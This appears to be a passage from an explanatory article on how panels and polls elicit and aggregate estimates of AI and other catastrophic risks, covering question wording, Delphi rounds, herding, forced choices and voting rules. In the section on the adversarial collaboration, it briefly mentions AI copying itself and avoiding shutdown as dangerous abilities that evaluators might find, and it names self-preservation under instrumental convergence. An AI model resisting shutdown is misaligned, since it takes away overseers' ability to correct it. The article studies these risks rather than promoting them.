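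Boxes also hide differences between small probabilities. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million would both go into "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares count as 2.5%. Medians can exaggerate small changes. After the talk, the mean rose by 6 percentage points, but the median moved up one box, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%.

Another question in the survey suggests that the audience itself mattered. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When other groups were asked an identically worded question, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording can't explain those differences, so the audience's interest in the subject, and perhaps the passage of time, must explain much of them. The same is probably true of the gap in the extinction estimates, although it's unclear how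 much of that gap came from the boxes or the added assumption. To find out, organisers would have to randomly assign members of one audience to different versions of the question.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. In the XPT, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the XPT superforecasters gave AI as a whole a 0.01% chance. The panels also differed in their members and dates, but anyone who compares the two figures without the definitions will greatly overstate the disagreement.

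The threshold can change the order of risks within one panel. In the table of superforecasters' medians, nuclear weapons are nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. For AI, the extinction median is about 18% of the catastrophe median, compared with 2% for nuclear weapons. So the superforecasters apparently thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to leave no survivors.

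Panels can make such distinctions only if members notice the size of the threshold, and people often don't. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Something similar may happen with probabilities. The XPT superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 amounts to about 1.2% by 2045 if the risk is the same every year. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The smaller disaster should be more likely, since any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the risk may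 rise later in the century.

The XPT's definition of extinction may have caused similar trouble. It required the population to fall to 5,000 or fewer, a loss of 99.99994%. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo guessed that many forecasters had imagined losses of between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 people alive. Grilo suggested asking about intermediate levels of survival to show whether a forecaster's probabilities fall as the disasters get worse.

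### Better ways to ask

Randomly varying the wording is the most reliable way to measure its effect, as the 2023 researcher survey shows. When a group ranks risks, different members should get different question formats, but each member should get the same format for every risk so that their own comparisons stay fair. The organisers can then publish the ranking under each format.

Reference events can help people who have no feel for small probabilities. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Karger put the actual figure for stings at around 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and lightning deaths are a much better guide to sting deaths than to AI risks.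 Karger's colleagues have begun a larger experiment on questions with known answers, and early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of small probabilities. Until there is more evidence, organisers should show events from the whole range of probabilities and give some members a different rarest example, to check whether answers follow that example and it is therefore acting as an anchor.

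Changing percentages to "1 in X" doesn't by itself make probabilities easier to understand. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes research in which people understood a weather forecast better as a 10% chance than as 1 time in 10. Frequencies can also be hard to picture. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists struggled to imagine 100 patients with the same rare combination of features. A panel judging AI risks would find it even harder to imagine 100 versions of this century.

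A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that certainty is 0, a 1 in 100 chance is 2 and a 1 in a million chance is 6. On this scale, the public's two medians for AI extinction would be 1.7 and 7.5. The proposal also labels numbers with familiar events, such as being struck by lightning in a given year at 5.4. Such labels matter because the cancer specialists found a plain line from 0 to 1 unhelpful and tended to space their marks for appearance. But the choice of scale still affects the answer of anyone who marks the middle, which means 1 in 10,000 on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8 and 50% on a percentage scale. In a comment on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Stan Pinsent suggested letting people choose an order of magnitude and then narrow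 it down. This makes the task easier, though the choice of ranges could still influence the answers.

Consistency checks take little effort. The probability of an event by 2050 can't be lower than its probability by 2030, and extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe. One XPT participant recalled forecasters who broke the rule about dates. Software can flag such errors so that members can correct them. Pinsent also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics might reconsider on seeing that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk. These checks find contradictions between answers but can't show whether the answers are too high or too low overall. The public's median answers in percentages and in odds differ by a factor of more than half a million, yet both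 sets pass because each makes extinction from AI less likely than extinction from all causes together.

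## Letting members see each other's answers: Delphi rounds and herding

A member who has misread a definition or missed an important fact can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Other members may notice the mistake, so many organisers show members the panel's answers and ask again. In experiments, this nearly always increases agreement but improves accuracy only under some conditions. It can also reverse the order of two risks even when nobody has learned anything new about either.

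### The Delphi method

The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for military questions. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer sought the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven people, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

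*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features of the Delphi method. Members answer anonymously, usually by questionnaire. The organisers control the feedback, typically by sending members a statistical summary between rounds. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, so members don't have to agree on a joint statement. Anonymity should stop members from deferring to the most senior person, and written rounds should stop the most talkative person from taking over.

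These features don't protect a panel against a mistake that most members share, such as one they all picked up from the same flawed paper. They also can't fix a biased choice of members or a bad question.

The feedback can put pressure on members too. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which organisers ask members outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend their answers or reconsider them. About half the panel is outside that range, and moving inside it takes less effort than writing a defence. Dalkey found that opinions converged strongly in most cases. Because Delphi studies usually end with a narrow spread of answers, that spread is weak evidence that the members learned anything.

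### How a cascade starts

Herding means moving towards other people's answers more than the information in them warrants. A related problem, the information cascade, can arise even when everyone reasons well. People answer one after another, and at some point each new person has good reason to ignore their own evidence and copy the earlier answers. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the classic models in 1992.

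Suppose 25 members say in turn whether AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI-designed pathogens are the greater danger. Suppose also that the right answer is pathogens, and that each member's private evidence has a 70% chance of pointing to it. The first two members' evidence happens to point to cyberattacks.

| Member | Own evidence points to | Earlier answers | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyberattacks | none | cyberattacks |
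| 2 | cyberattacks | 1 for cyberattacks | cyberattacks |
| 3 | pathogens | 2 for cyberattacks | cyberattacks |
| 4 | pathogens | 3 for cyberattacks | cyberattacks |

Member 3 has two pieces of evidence for cyberattacks and one for pathogens. The odds in favour of cyberattacks are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a probability of 70%, so member 3 is right to answer "cyberattacks" too. Member 4 knows that member 3 would have said "cyberattacks" whatever their own evidence, so member 4 and everyone after are in the same position as member 3. The group never learns what evidence 23 of its members had.

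The first two members are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, the next two start over. The panel therefore ends up in a wrong cascade in 9 out of 58 cases, about 16%. If all 25 members answered without seeing each other's answers, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes a university open day where a researcher named King asked 82 people to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Their median guess was 751, and the jar held 752. Other groups knew the previous guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all earlier guesses, and their medians were too high, ranging from 882 to 1,109.

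A Delphi study avoids cascades in the first round because everyone answers before seeing anyone else's answers. Herding can still begin in the second round. Members are sometimes justified in changing their answers, and one who learns that 17 of 25 people independently reached the opposite conclusion should probably switch. But if those 17 all relied on the same report, their answers amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and members can't tell the two cases apart from a histogram of the answers.

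Anonymity doesn't remove the influence either. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence in a laboratory version of Delphi, even though the anonymous participants saw very little information and even when the questions were purely logical. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had been willing to say they were undecided. Organisers of AI panels could therefore record how sure members are in the first round and check whether most of the later changes come from the unsure ones.

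### When other people's answers help

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest. The researchers paid for accuracy, so no one gained by conforming.

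In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, when students saw other people's answers, the spread of answers narrowed sharply but the group's error barely changed. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, so someone relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it. The students also became more confident. The researchers recommend collecting estimates before people influence each other.

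Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (everyone had equal influence), a centralised network (one person had much more influence than the rest) or a control group. People in the networks answered alone, saw the average of their neighbours' answers and then revised their own. People in the control groups revised without seeing other answers. Penn Engineering, the news site of the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, reports that the decentralised groups became much more accurate, while the control groups, if anything, got slightly worse.

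An example shows how both results are possible. Suppose five members estimate how many power cuts AI-assisted attacks will cause next year, and the true number turns out to be 10. They answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, see the average of 30, and revise.

| Who moves | Revised answers | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to 30 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 |
| The most accurate member moves only a tenth of the way | 12, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 28.4 |
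| The least accurate member moves only a tenth of the way | 20, 25, 30, 35, 48 | 31.6 |

In the first row the spread halves and the mean stays exactly where it was, much as in the Zurich experiment. The members do get better individually. Lorenz and colleagues use a formula that explains this:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

The group's error is 600 − 200 = 400 before the revision and 450 − 50 = 400 afterwards. The members' average error and the diversity of their answers both fell by 150, so the group's answer is no more accurate.

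In the second row the group improves because the most accurate member is also the most stubborn. Becker and colleagues explain their result the same way, saying that people who knew more changed their answers less, so the average drifted towards them. For questions about AI risk, it's unclear whether the stubborn members are the accurate ones. Someone may refuse to change their answer because they have spent a career on the subject, or because they have publicly committed to one side.

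Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and Becker. They found that the effect of influence depends on two things together, how much one person dominates and how skewed the first answers are. In their model, the group's answer is

ω × the central member's answer + (1 − ω) × the mean of all first answers

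where ω is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if the central member decides alone. Suppose five members answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, the truth is 3, and ω is one third. The plain mean is 10. If the central member is one of the first four, the group's answer is between 7 and 8, which is closer to the truth. Only if the central member is the one who said 40 does it get worse, at 20. But if the answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the plain mean is already correct and four of the five possible central members would spoil it.

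Almaatouq and colleagues treat Delphi as relatively decentralised and open discussion as centralised, because some people in a discussion talk more or persuade better. This difference may also explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether groups should exchange numbers or talk freely. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that the studies conflicted because they assumed one method was always better.

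Estimates of AI risk tend to be very skewed, which by this account weakens the case for Delphi. However, the model assumes the central member is chosen at random. In a real discussion about AI, the most influential person is often known for a strong view, and could easily be the one who said 40. The reanalysis also covers only quantities with a known true answer, so it doesn't show how a panel should settle questions of value.

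### Which summary to show

Organisers can reduce the effect of skewed answers by choosing carefully what feedback to show. For two of their six questions, the students in Zurich saw the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses had pushed well above most answers. Most answers were too low, so seeing the mean led people to revise upwards, towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues note that this may explain the slight fall in the group's error and that the effect might differ for other questions.

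The summary that organisers show members can determine which risk ranks first. Suppose five members put the chance of disaster A at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, and all of them put the chance of disaster B at 5%. Each member then moves their estimate for each disaster halfway towards the figure the organisers show.

| Disaster A | First round | After seeing the mean (10%) | After seeing the median (3%) |
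|---|---|---|---|
| Members' answers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 40 | 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 25 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 21.5 |
| Mean | 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Median | 3% | 6.5% | 3% |

If the organisers rank by the median, B starts out ahead. After members see the mean, A leads by 6.5% to 5%, because one member's answer of 40% raised the mean and the others moved towards it. If the organisers had shown the median, B would have stayed ahead. Ranking by the median no longer limits the influence of extreme answers once members have adjusted their own towards a mean. Showing the whole distribution avoids choosing one number, though members may still focus on its peak.

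### Does Delphi work?

RAND itself published one of the harshest critiques of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged the method by the usual standards for experiments, test design and sampling and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for informal brainstorming.

Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. Woudenberg thought members agreed mainly because the statistical feedback pressed them to conform, and that they weren't learning from each other's information.

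Rowe and Wright were more positive in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). They counted 16 comparisons between Delphi groups and the averaged answers of people who never saw each other's responses. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They warned that many of these studies used students and simple factual questions, and gave much more limited feedback than real Delphi panels get.

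The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because members can move under social pressure and the average can still improve if the better-informed members resist that pressure more. The evidence favours Delphi over a committee meeting when the question has a factual answer. There is almost no evidence on forecasts about unprecedented disasters.

Reasons seem to be better feedback than bare statistics. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some forecasters the group's statistics and others the reasons behind people's forecasts. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. But reasons take much longer to write and read, so a panel rating dozens of risks may skip most of them.

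### The rounds in the 272-expert study

After a round, Saeri and colleagues showed panel members histograms of the ratings and the other members' anonymous comments, with an AI-written summary above them. The researchers also filled in each member's earlier answers on the new form to save time.

Some members' comments show that they read the feedback and argued with it. One wrote that other experts weren't appreciating how often users deliberately prompt AI systems for toxic content. Another was surprised that more people didn't see the arts and recreation sector as vulnerable to such content. A third compared AI to a knife and called it wishful thinking to say that bias comes from developers' choices about training and data. These members were not herding, but people who conform have less reason to comment.

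The AI-written summaries add a new kind of influence. The supplement reproduces the feedback on misalignment, which includes a summary of 12 comments on members' reasoning. According to the summary, "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough. But 125 members claimed expertise in misalignment, so the summary covers at most about a tenth of the raters. It starts with the worried experts and leaves those who find the risk implausible until near the end. A summary that everyone reads acts much like the central member of a network, and a different model, or the same model given the comments in another order, might have produced one with a different emphasis. Organisers could test for this influence by giving random halves of the panel different summaries.

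Starting a new Delphi round with each member's previous answers filled in probably reduces herding, because members have to make an effort to change them. It also makes stability hard to interpret, since an unchanged answer could come from someone who considered the feedback and rejected it, or from someone who clicked through to the end.

Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues report between 34 and 163 raters per risk, the same numbers as claimed expertise in the full panel. The published averages therefore seem to include people who left early and so never revised their answers after feedback. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, their answers would at least still be in the results.

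It's also unclear how many times members could revise their severity ratings. The methods section describes initial ratings in round 1 and revisions in rounds 2 and 3. But the supplement labels its example of vulnerability feedback as coming from rounds 2 and 3, and its example of severity feedback as coming from round 3 only, so members may have received severity feedback just once.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much any answer changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the feedback altered the ranking. The study's public data could show this if they include every round's answers and use the same ID for each member throughout. An analyst would first recompute the ranking from round 1 alone. If dangerous capabilities and weapons already led then, herding can't explain their position.

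The next step would be to measure how far members moved towards the group. Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, saw an average of 22% and moved to 16% covered half the distance. But some movement towards the average would happen without any feedback, because a person who gave an unusually high answer partly by accident will tend to give a lower one next time. Lorenz and colleagues could separate this effect from the influence of feedback because each student answered two of the six questions repeatedly without seeing anyone else's answers. The Delphi study had no such control, but a future one could withhold the feedback from a random third of the raters until the end, or about 30 people per risk on average.

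### A consensus rule that favours the extremes

Besides severity, members rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk and how responsible each type was for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues define consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. The supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

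If 55% of members answer 5, 38% answer 4 and 7% answer lower, the panel has reached consensus under the rules in the supplement and the charts, but not under the rule in the methods section.

Saeri and colleagues found consensus in 81% of the cases where the median vulnerability was 5, "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was 3, "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The scale itself produces part of this pattern, because the median can be 5 only if at least half the members chose 5. The 50% condition for consensus is then almost always met. When the median is 3, perhaps only a third of members chose 3.

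The end of the scale also hides disagreement. Suppose members' underlying views on every question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each member picks the nearest level, so anyone whose view lies beyond the end of the scale picks the last one.

| Centre of the panel's views | Share on the median | Share within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 83% |
| 4 | 35% | 91% |
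| 5 | 68% | 91% |

Under the methods section's rule, this panel reaches consensus only at 5, although its members disagree by the same amount in every case in the table. Under the charts' rule, it also reaches consensus at 4. The comments give some reason to think that real agreement may still be higher at the extremes, but the gap between 81% and 14% overstates the difference. Publishing the full distribution of answers for each question would let readers judge how large the difference is.

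A fixed threshold is also unreliable for small groups. Suppose that exactly 90% of all comparable experts would answer within one point of the median. A sample of 34, the number who claimed expertise in environmental harm, would then meet the 90% condition only about 55% of the time.

None of these rules applies to the severity ranking, because Saeri and colleagues considered a consensus threshold unsuitable for points spread over several levels. They report that members disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. The published top five is an average of views that stayed far apart, though the term "Delphi study" suggests to many readers that the panel reached agreement.

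### Discussions that didn't converge

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and specialists had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's views on AI.

The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, but the superforecasters' also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the superforecasters weren't moving towards the experts. The gap between the medians shrank by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, while their ratio fell only from 12 to 8. An organiser could report convergence by citing the gap or deadlock by citing the ratio.

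Karger and colleagues find this stalemate less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm their existing views. They give the same explanation for the extreme long-range forecasts of the people most worried about AI. Those people also expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. The group's statistics should therefore have been new information to them, yet the two sides remained far apart.

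The second project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read background material, debated online and held video calls over eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

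The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century doesn't seem to explain it either. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median forecast was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and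 how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair.

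The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side by default. Another replied that this was probably true, but that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records was still a strong sign that the arguments were too weak.

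The organisers had picked people because they disagreed strongly, so this was a hard test. An ordinary panel may include more people who haven't met the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Feedback that includes reasons could raise or lower some of these people's ratings. It probably wouldn't settle the disagreement among people who already know the arguments, and three rounds of questionnaires give them far less opportunity to resolve it than the eight-week project did.

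One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in that project was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. It's sensible to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their minds, but if each member waits for the others to do so first, the whole group can keep its forecasts after the evidence has changed, or revise them together because of one person. Its 11 forecasts then contain much less evidence than 11 independent forecasts would.

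## Forced choices, rankings and voting rules

A panel that stays divided after discussion still has to produce one ranking. The organisers can have members rate each risk separately or make them choose between risks, and they can count the choices in several ways. Either decision can change which risk comes first. In an example below, 100 members rank three AI risks, and three common counting rules applied to those same rankings each put a different risk first.

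### Five ways to ask

A forced choice requires members to pick or rank risks, so one risk can rise only if another falls. With separate ratings, a worried member can rate every risk as severe. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. The table compares the main formats for a list of 24 risks, the same number as in the Delphi study.

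| Format | Work for each member | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each risk | 24 ratings | ties and the size of gaps | which risk comes first if several get the same rating |
| Picking three | 3 ticks | the risks a member cares about most | their order, and everything from fourth place down |
| Full ranking | 24 places | the whole order | ties and the size of gaps |
| Paired comparisons | up to 276 choices | the order, and any contradictions in it | the size of gaps |
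| Best-worst choice | about 48 choices | the order, including the least serious risks | whether even the top risk is worrying |

In best-worst choice, a member sees a few risks at a time and marks the most and the least serious. With four risks on the screen, those two marks give the order of five of the six pairs, so the method takes far fewer answers than comparing every pair. Showing each of the 24 risks four times takes 24 such screens.

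None of the four forced-choice formats records how strongly a member feels. Suppose one member puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% for weapons and 29% for misalignment, while another puts them at 30% and 1%. Both would give the same ranking, with weapons first. A member who considers two risks equally dangerous has to invent an order unless the form allows ties, and may just copy the order on the page.

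Forced choices remove differences in how people use a rating scale, which makes them attractive when different members rate different risks or when a panel covers many countries.

### Polls on what might end humanity

Question format matters a lot in polls about extinction. In YouGov's poll of 1,000 US adult citizens, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and an estimated 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. The two polls are compatible, because someone who thinks nuclear war is very likely to end humanity and AI somewhat likely would be in the 44% but not the 4%.

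YouGov used its own panel of volunteers, while Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Both adjusted their results to match the population. The best evidence that the question format mattered more than the sample is in the Rethink Priorities poll itself, where 22% of the same respondents rated AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. YouGov's question set no time limit, which probably explains part of the remaining gap between 22% and 44%.

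Even with separate ratings, AI's rank depended on whether people rated concern or likelihood. It came fifth of the nine causes by concern and seventh by likelihood. An act of God came third by likelihood, at 62%, but just behind AI by concern, at 42%, perhaps because some people who expect a divine end to the world aren't afraid of it.

A newer poll used both a rating and a forced choice with the same sample. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both. But the forced choice doesn't show that the other 25% don't care, because a voter who worries about AI, and slightly more about wages and health care, has no picks left for it.

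Lists can also lead people to choose risks they wouldn't have named on their own. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them any options, and an estimated 9% named AI. In a YouGov poll the year before, 17% of British respondents picked it from a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The format seems to have affected the percentages more than the order, since nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and objects from space came ahead of AI in both polls.

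American results don't show the same effect. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of 1,128 US adult citizens chose AI when allowed to pick up to three causes from a list. Four months later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies public awareness of these dangers, found that 24% of 300 Americans named AI unprompted. Its respondents were Prolific users, who may follow technology more closely than most people. It also asked for three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose only about two on average.

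The Existential Risk Observatory found that 7% of respondents named AI unprompted as an extinction risk in December 2022, and 34% did in its latest survey, in 2026. The ten-point rise since December 2025 is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of 300, though the organisation calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. A reader objected that people can put AI in their top three while holding very different views of how likely extinction is. For example, someone who thinks all extinction risks are negligible can still name three.

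A forced choice can also make two groups seem to disagree about AI when they mainly disagree about something else. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. Democrats may worry about AI just as much but choose climate change first. Rethink Priorities offers a similar explanation for its finding that supporters of Reform, a right-wing British party, were the most likely to name AI. Asking both groups to rate each risk separately would show whether they differ in how much they worry about AI.

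### How two annual risk reports count

The insurer AXA and the World Economic Forum both publish annual risk rankings that include AI, but they count answers differently. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), the polling company Ipsos had 3,595 experts rank their top five of 25 risks by potential impact over the next five to ten years. An expert's first choice earned five points, the second four, and so on down to one for the fifth, while the other 20 risks earned none.

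This rule favours broad agreement. A risk that 30% of experts put first and nobody else picks would average 1.5 points per expert, while one that everybody puts fourth would average 2. The label "experts" should also be read with some care, because AXA employed 82% of them and the survey included all staff, whatever their field.

"AI and big data" came fourth among the experts in 2025. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) puts it first among experts, ahead of climate change, and second among the public, up from seventh. A change to the list could explain some of that rise. According to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), respondents ranked 20 risks this time, including a new one, social fragmentation, so at least six of the old items must have been dropped or merged with others. The 2025 list had separate items for ethical risks of technology, smart and autonomous systems, and disruptive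 technologies. If AXA dropped any of these, experts who used to choose them could give those points to AI. But the list is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the Existential Risk Observatory measured growing awareness of AI over the same period without showing people a list.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026) ranked risks in two ways. Respondents picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counted the picks. They also rated the severity of every risk from 1 to 7 over two years and over ten, and the Forum took a plain average. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked eighth by picks but only 30th by average two-year severity.

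A longer horizon can't explain that fall, because AI ranked much higher over ten years than over two. The counting rule probably explains some of it. AI received 4% of the picks, or about 52 of 1,302 respondents, which put it eighth because most risks got 2% or less. If those 52 people rated AI's severity 7 and the other 1,053 people who answered the severity question rated it 3, its average would be 3.2. A small group of very worried people can therefore raise a risk's rank a lot in a count of single picks while barely changing its average. The two questions also asked about different things, since a crisis can be likely without being especially severe.

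### One panel, three winners

Suppose 100 members rank misalignment, disinformation and weapons from most to least urgent.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | misalignment | disinformation | weapons |
| 35 | weapons | disinformation | misalignment |
| 25 | disinformation | weapons | misalignment |

Under plurality voting, only first places count, so misalignment wins with 40. A runoff drops disinformation, which has the fewest first places, and passes its 25 votes to those members' second choice, weapons. Weapons then beats misalignment by 60 to 40. Disinformation wins under the Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. It also wins under pairwise majority, which picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes.

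| Rule | Misalignment | Disinformation | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | **40** | 25 | 35 |
| Runoff | 40 | out | **60** |
| Pick two | 40 | **100** | 60 |
| Borda count | 80 | **125** | 95 |
| Head-to-head wins | 0 | **2** | 1 |

Misalignment wins the plurality vote even though it loses head-to-head to each of the other risks by 60 to 40, because the majority who oppose it split their first choices among those other risks. Letting members pick two risks instead of one moves misalignment from first place to last, so an organiser who lets members pick "up to three" should have a reason for choosing that number.

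Disinformation wins in the last three rows as a compromise. Only a quarter of the panel put it first, but nobody put it last. That is a good reason to choose it when members with different values must share a budget, but a weaker one when they are estimating a fact. If the 40 members who fear misalignment have evidence that the others lack, the compromise may be the wrong answer.

The rankings don't show which risk would have the highest average rating. Suppose the 40 members who rank misalignment first rate it 10 out of 10, disinformation 2 and weapons 1, while everyone else gives 6, 5 and 4 to their first, second and third choices. Misalignment then averages 6.4, disinformation 4.05 and weapons 3.75. If instead the 35 members who rank weapons first give their choices 10, 2 and 1, and the other 65 give 6, 5 and 4, weapons comes first with an average of 6.35, even though no member's ranking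 has changed.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids all such problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining members' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy four conditions that each look reasonable.

The rule has to produce a consistent order from any rankings the members might hand in. It also has to respect unanimity, so if all 100 members put weapons above misalignment, the group ranking must too. There must be no dictator, meaning no member whose preferences between risks become the group's whatever the others think.

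The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's order of misalignment and weapons to depend only on how each member orders those two, whatever they think of disinformation. Plurality voting fails it. With all three risks listed, misalignment leads weapons by 40 to 35. If the organisers delete disinformation, weapons leads by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about either risk.

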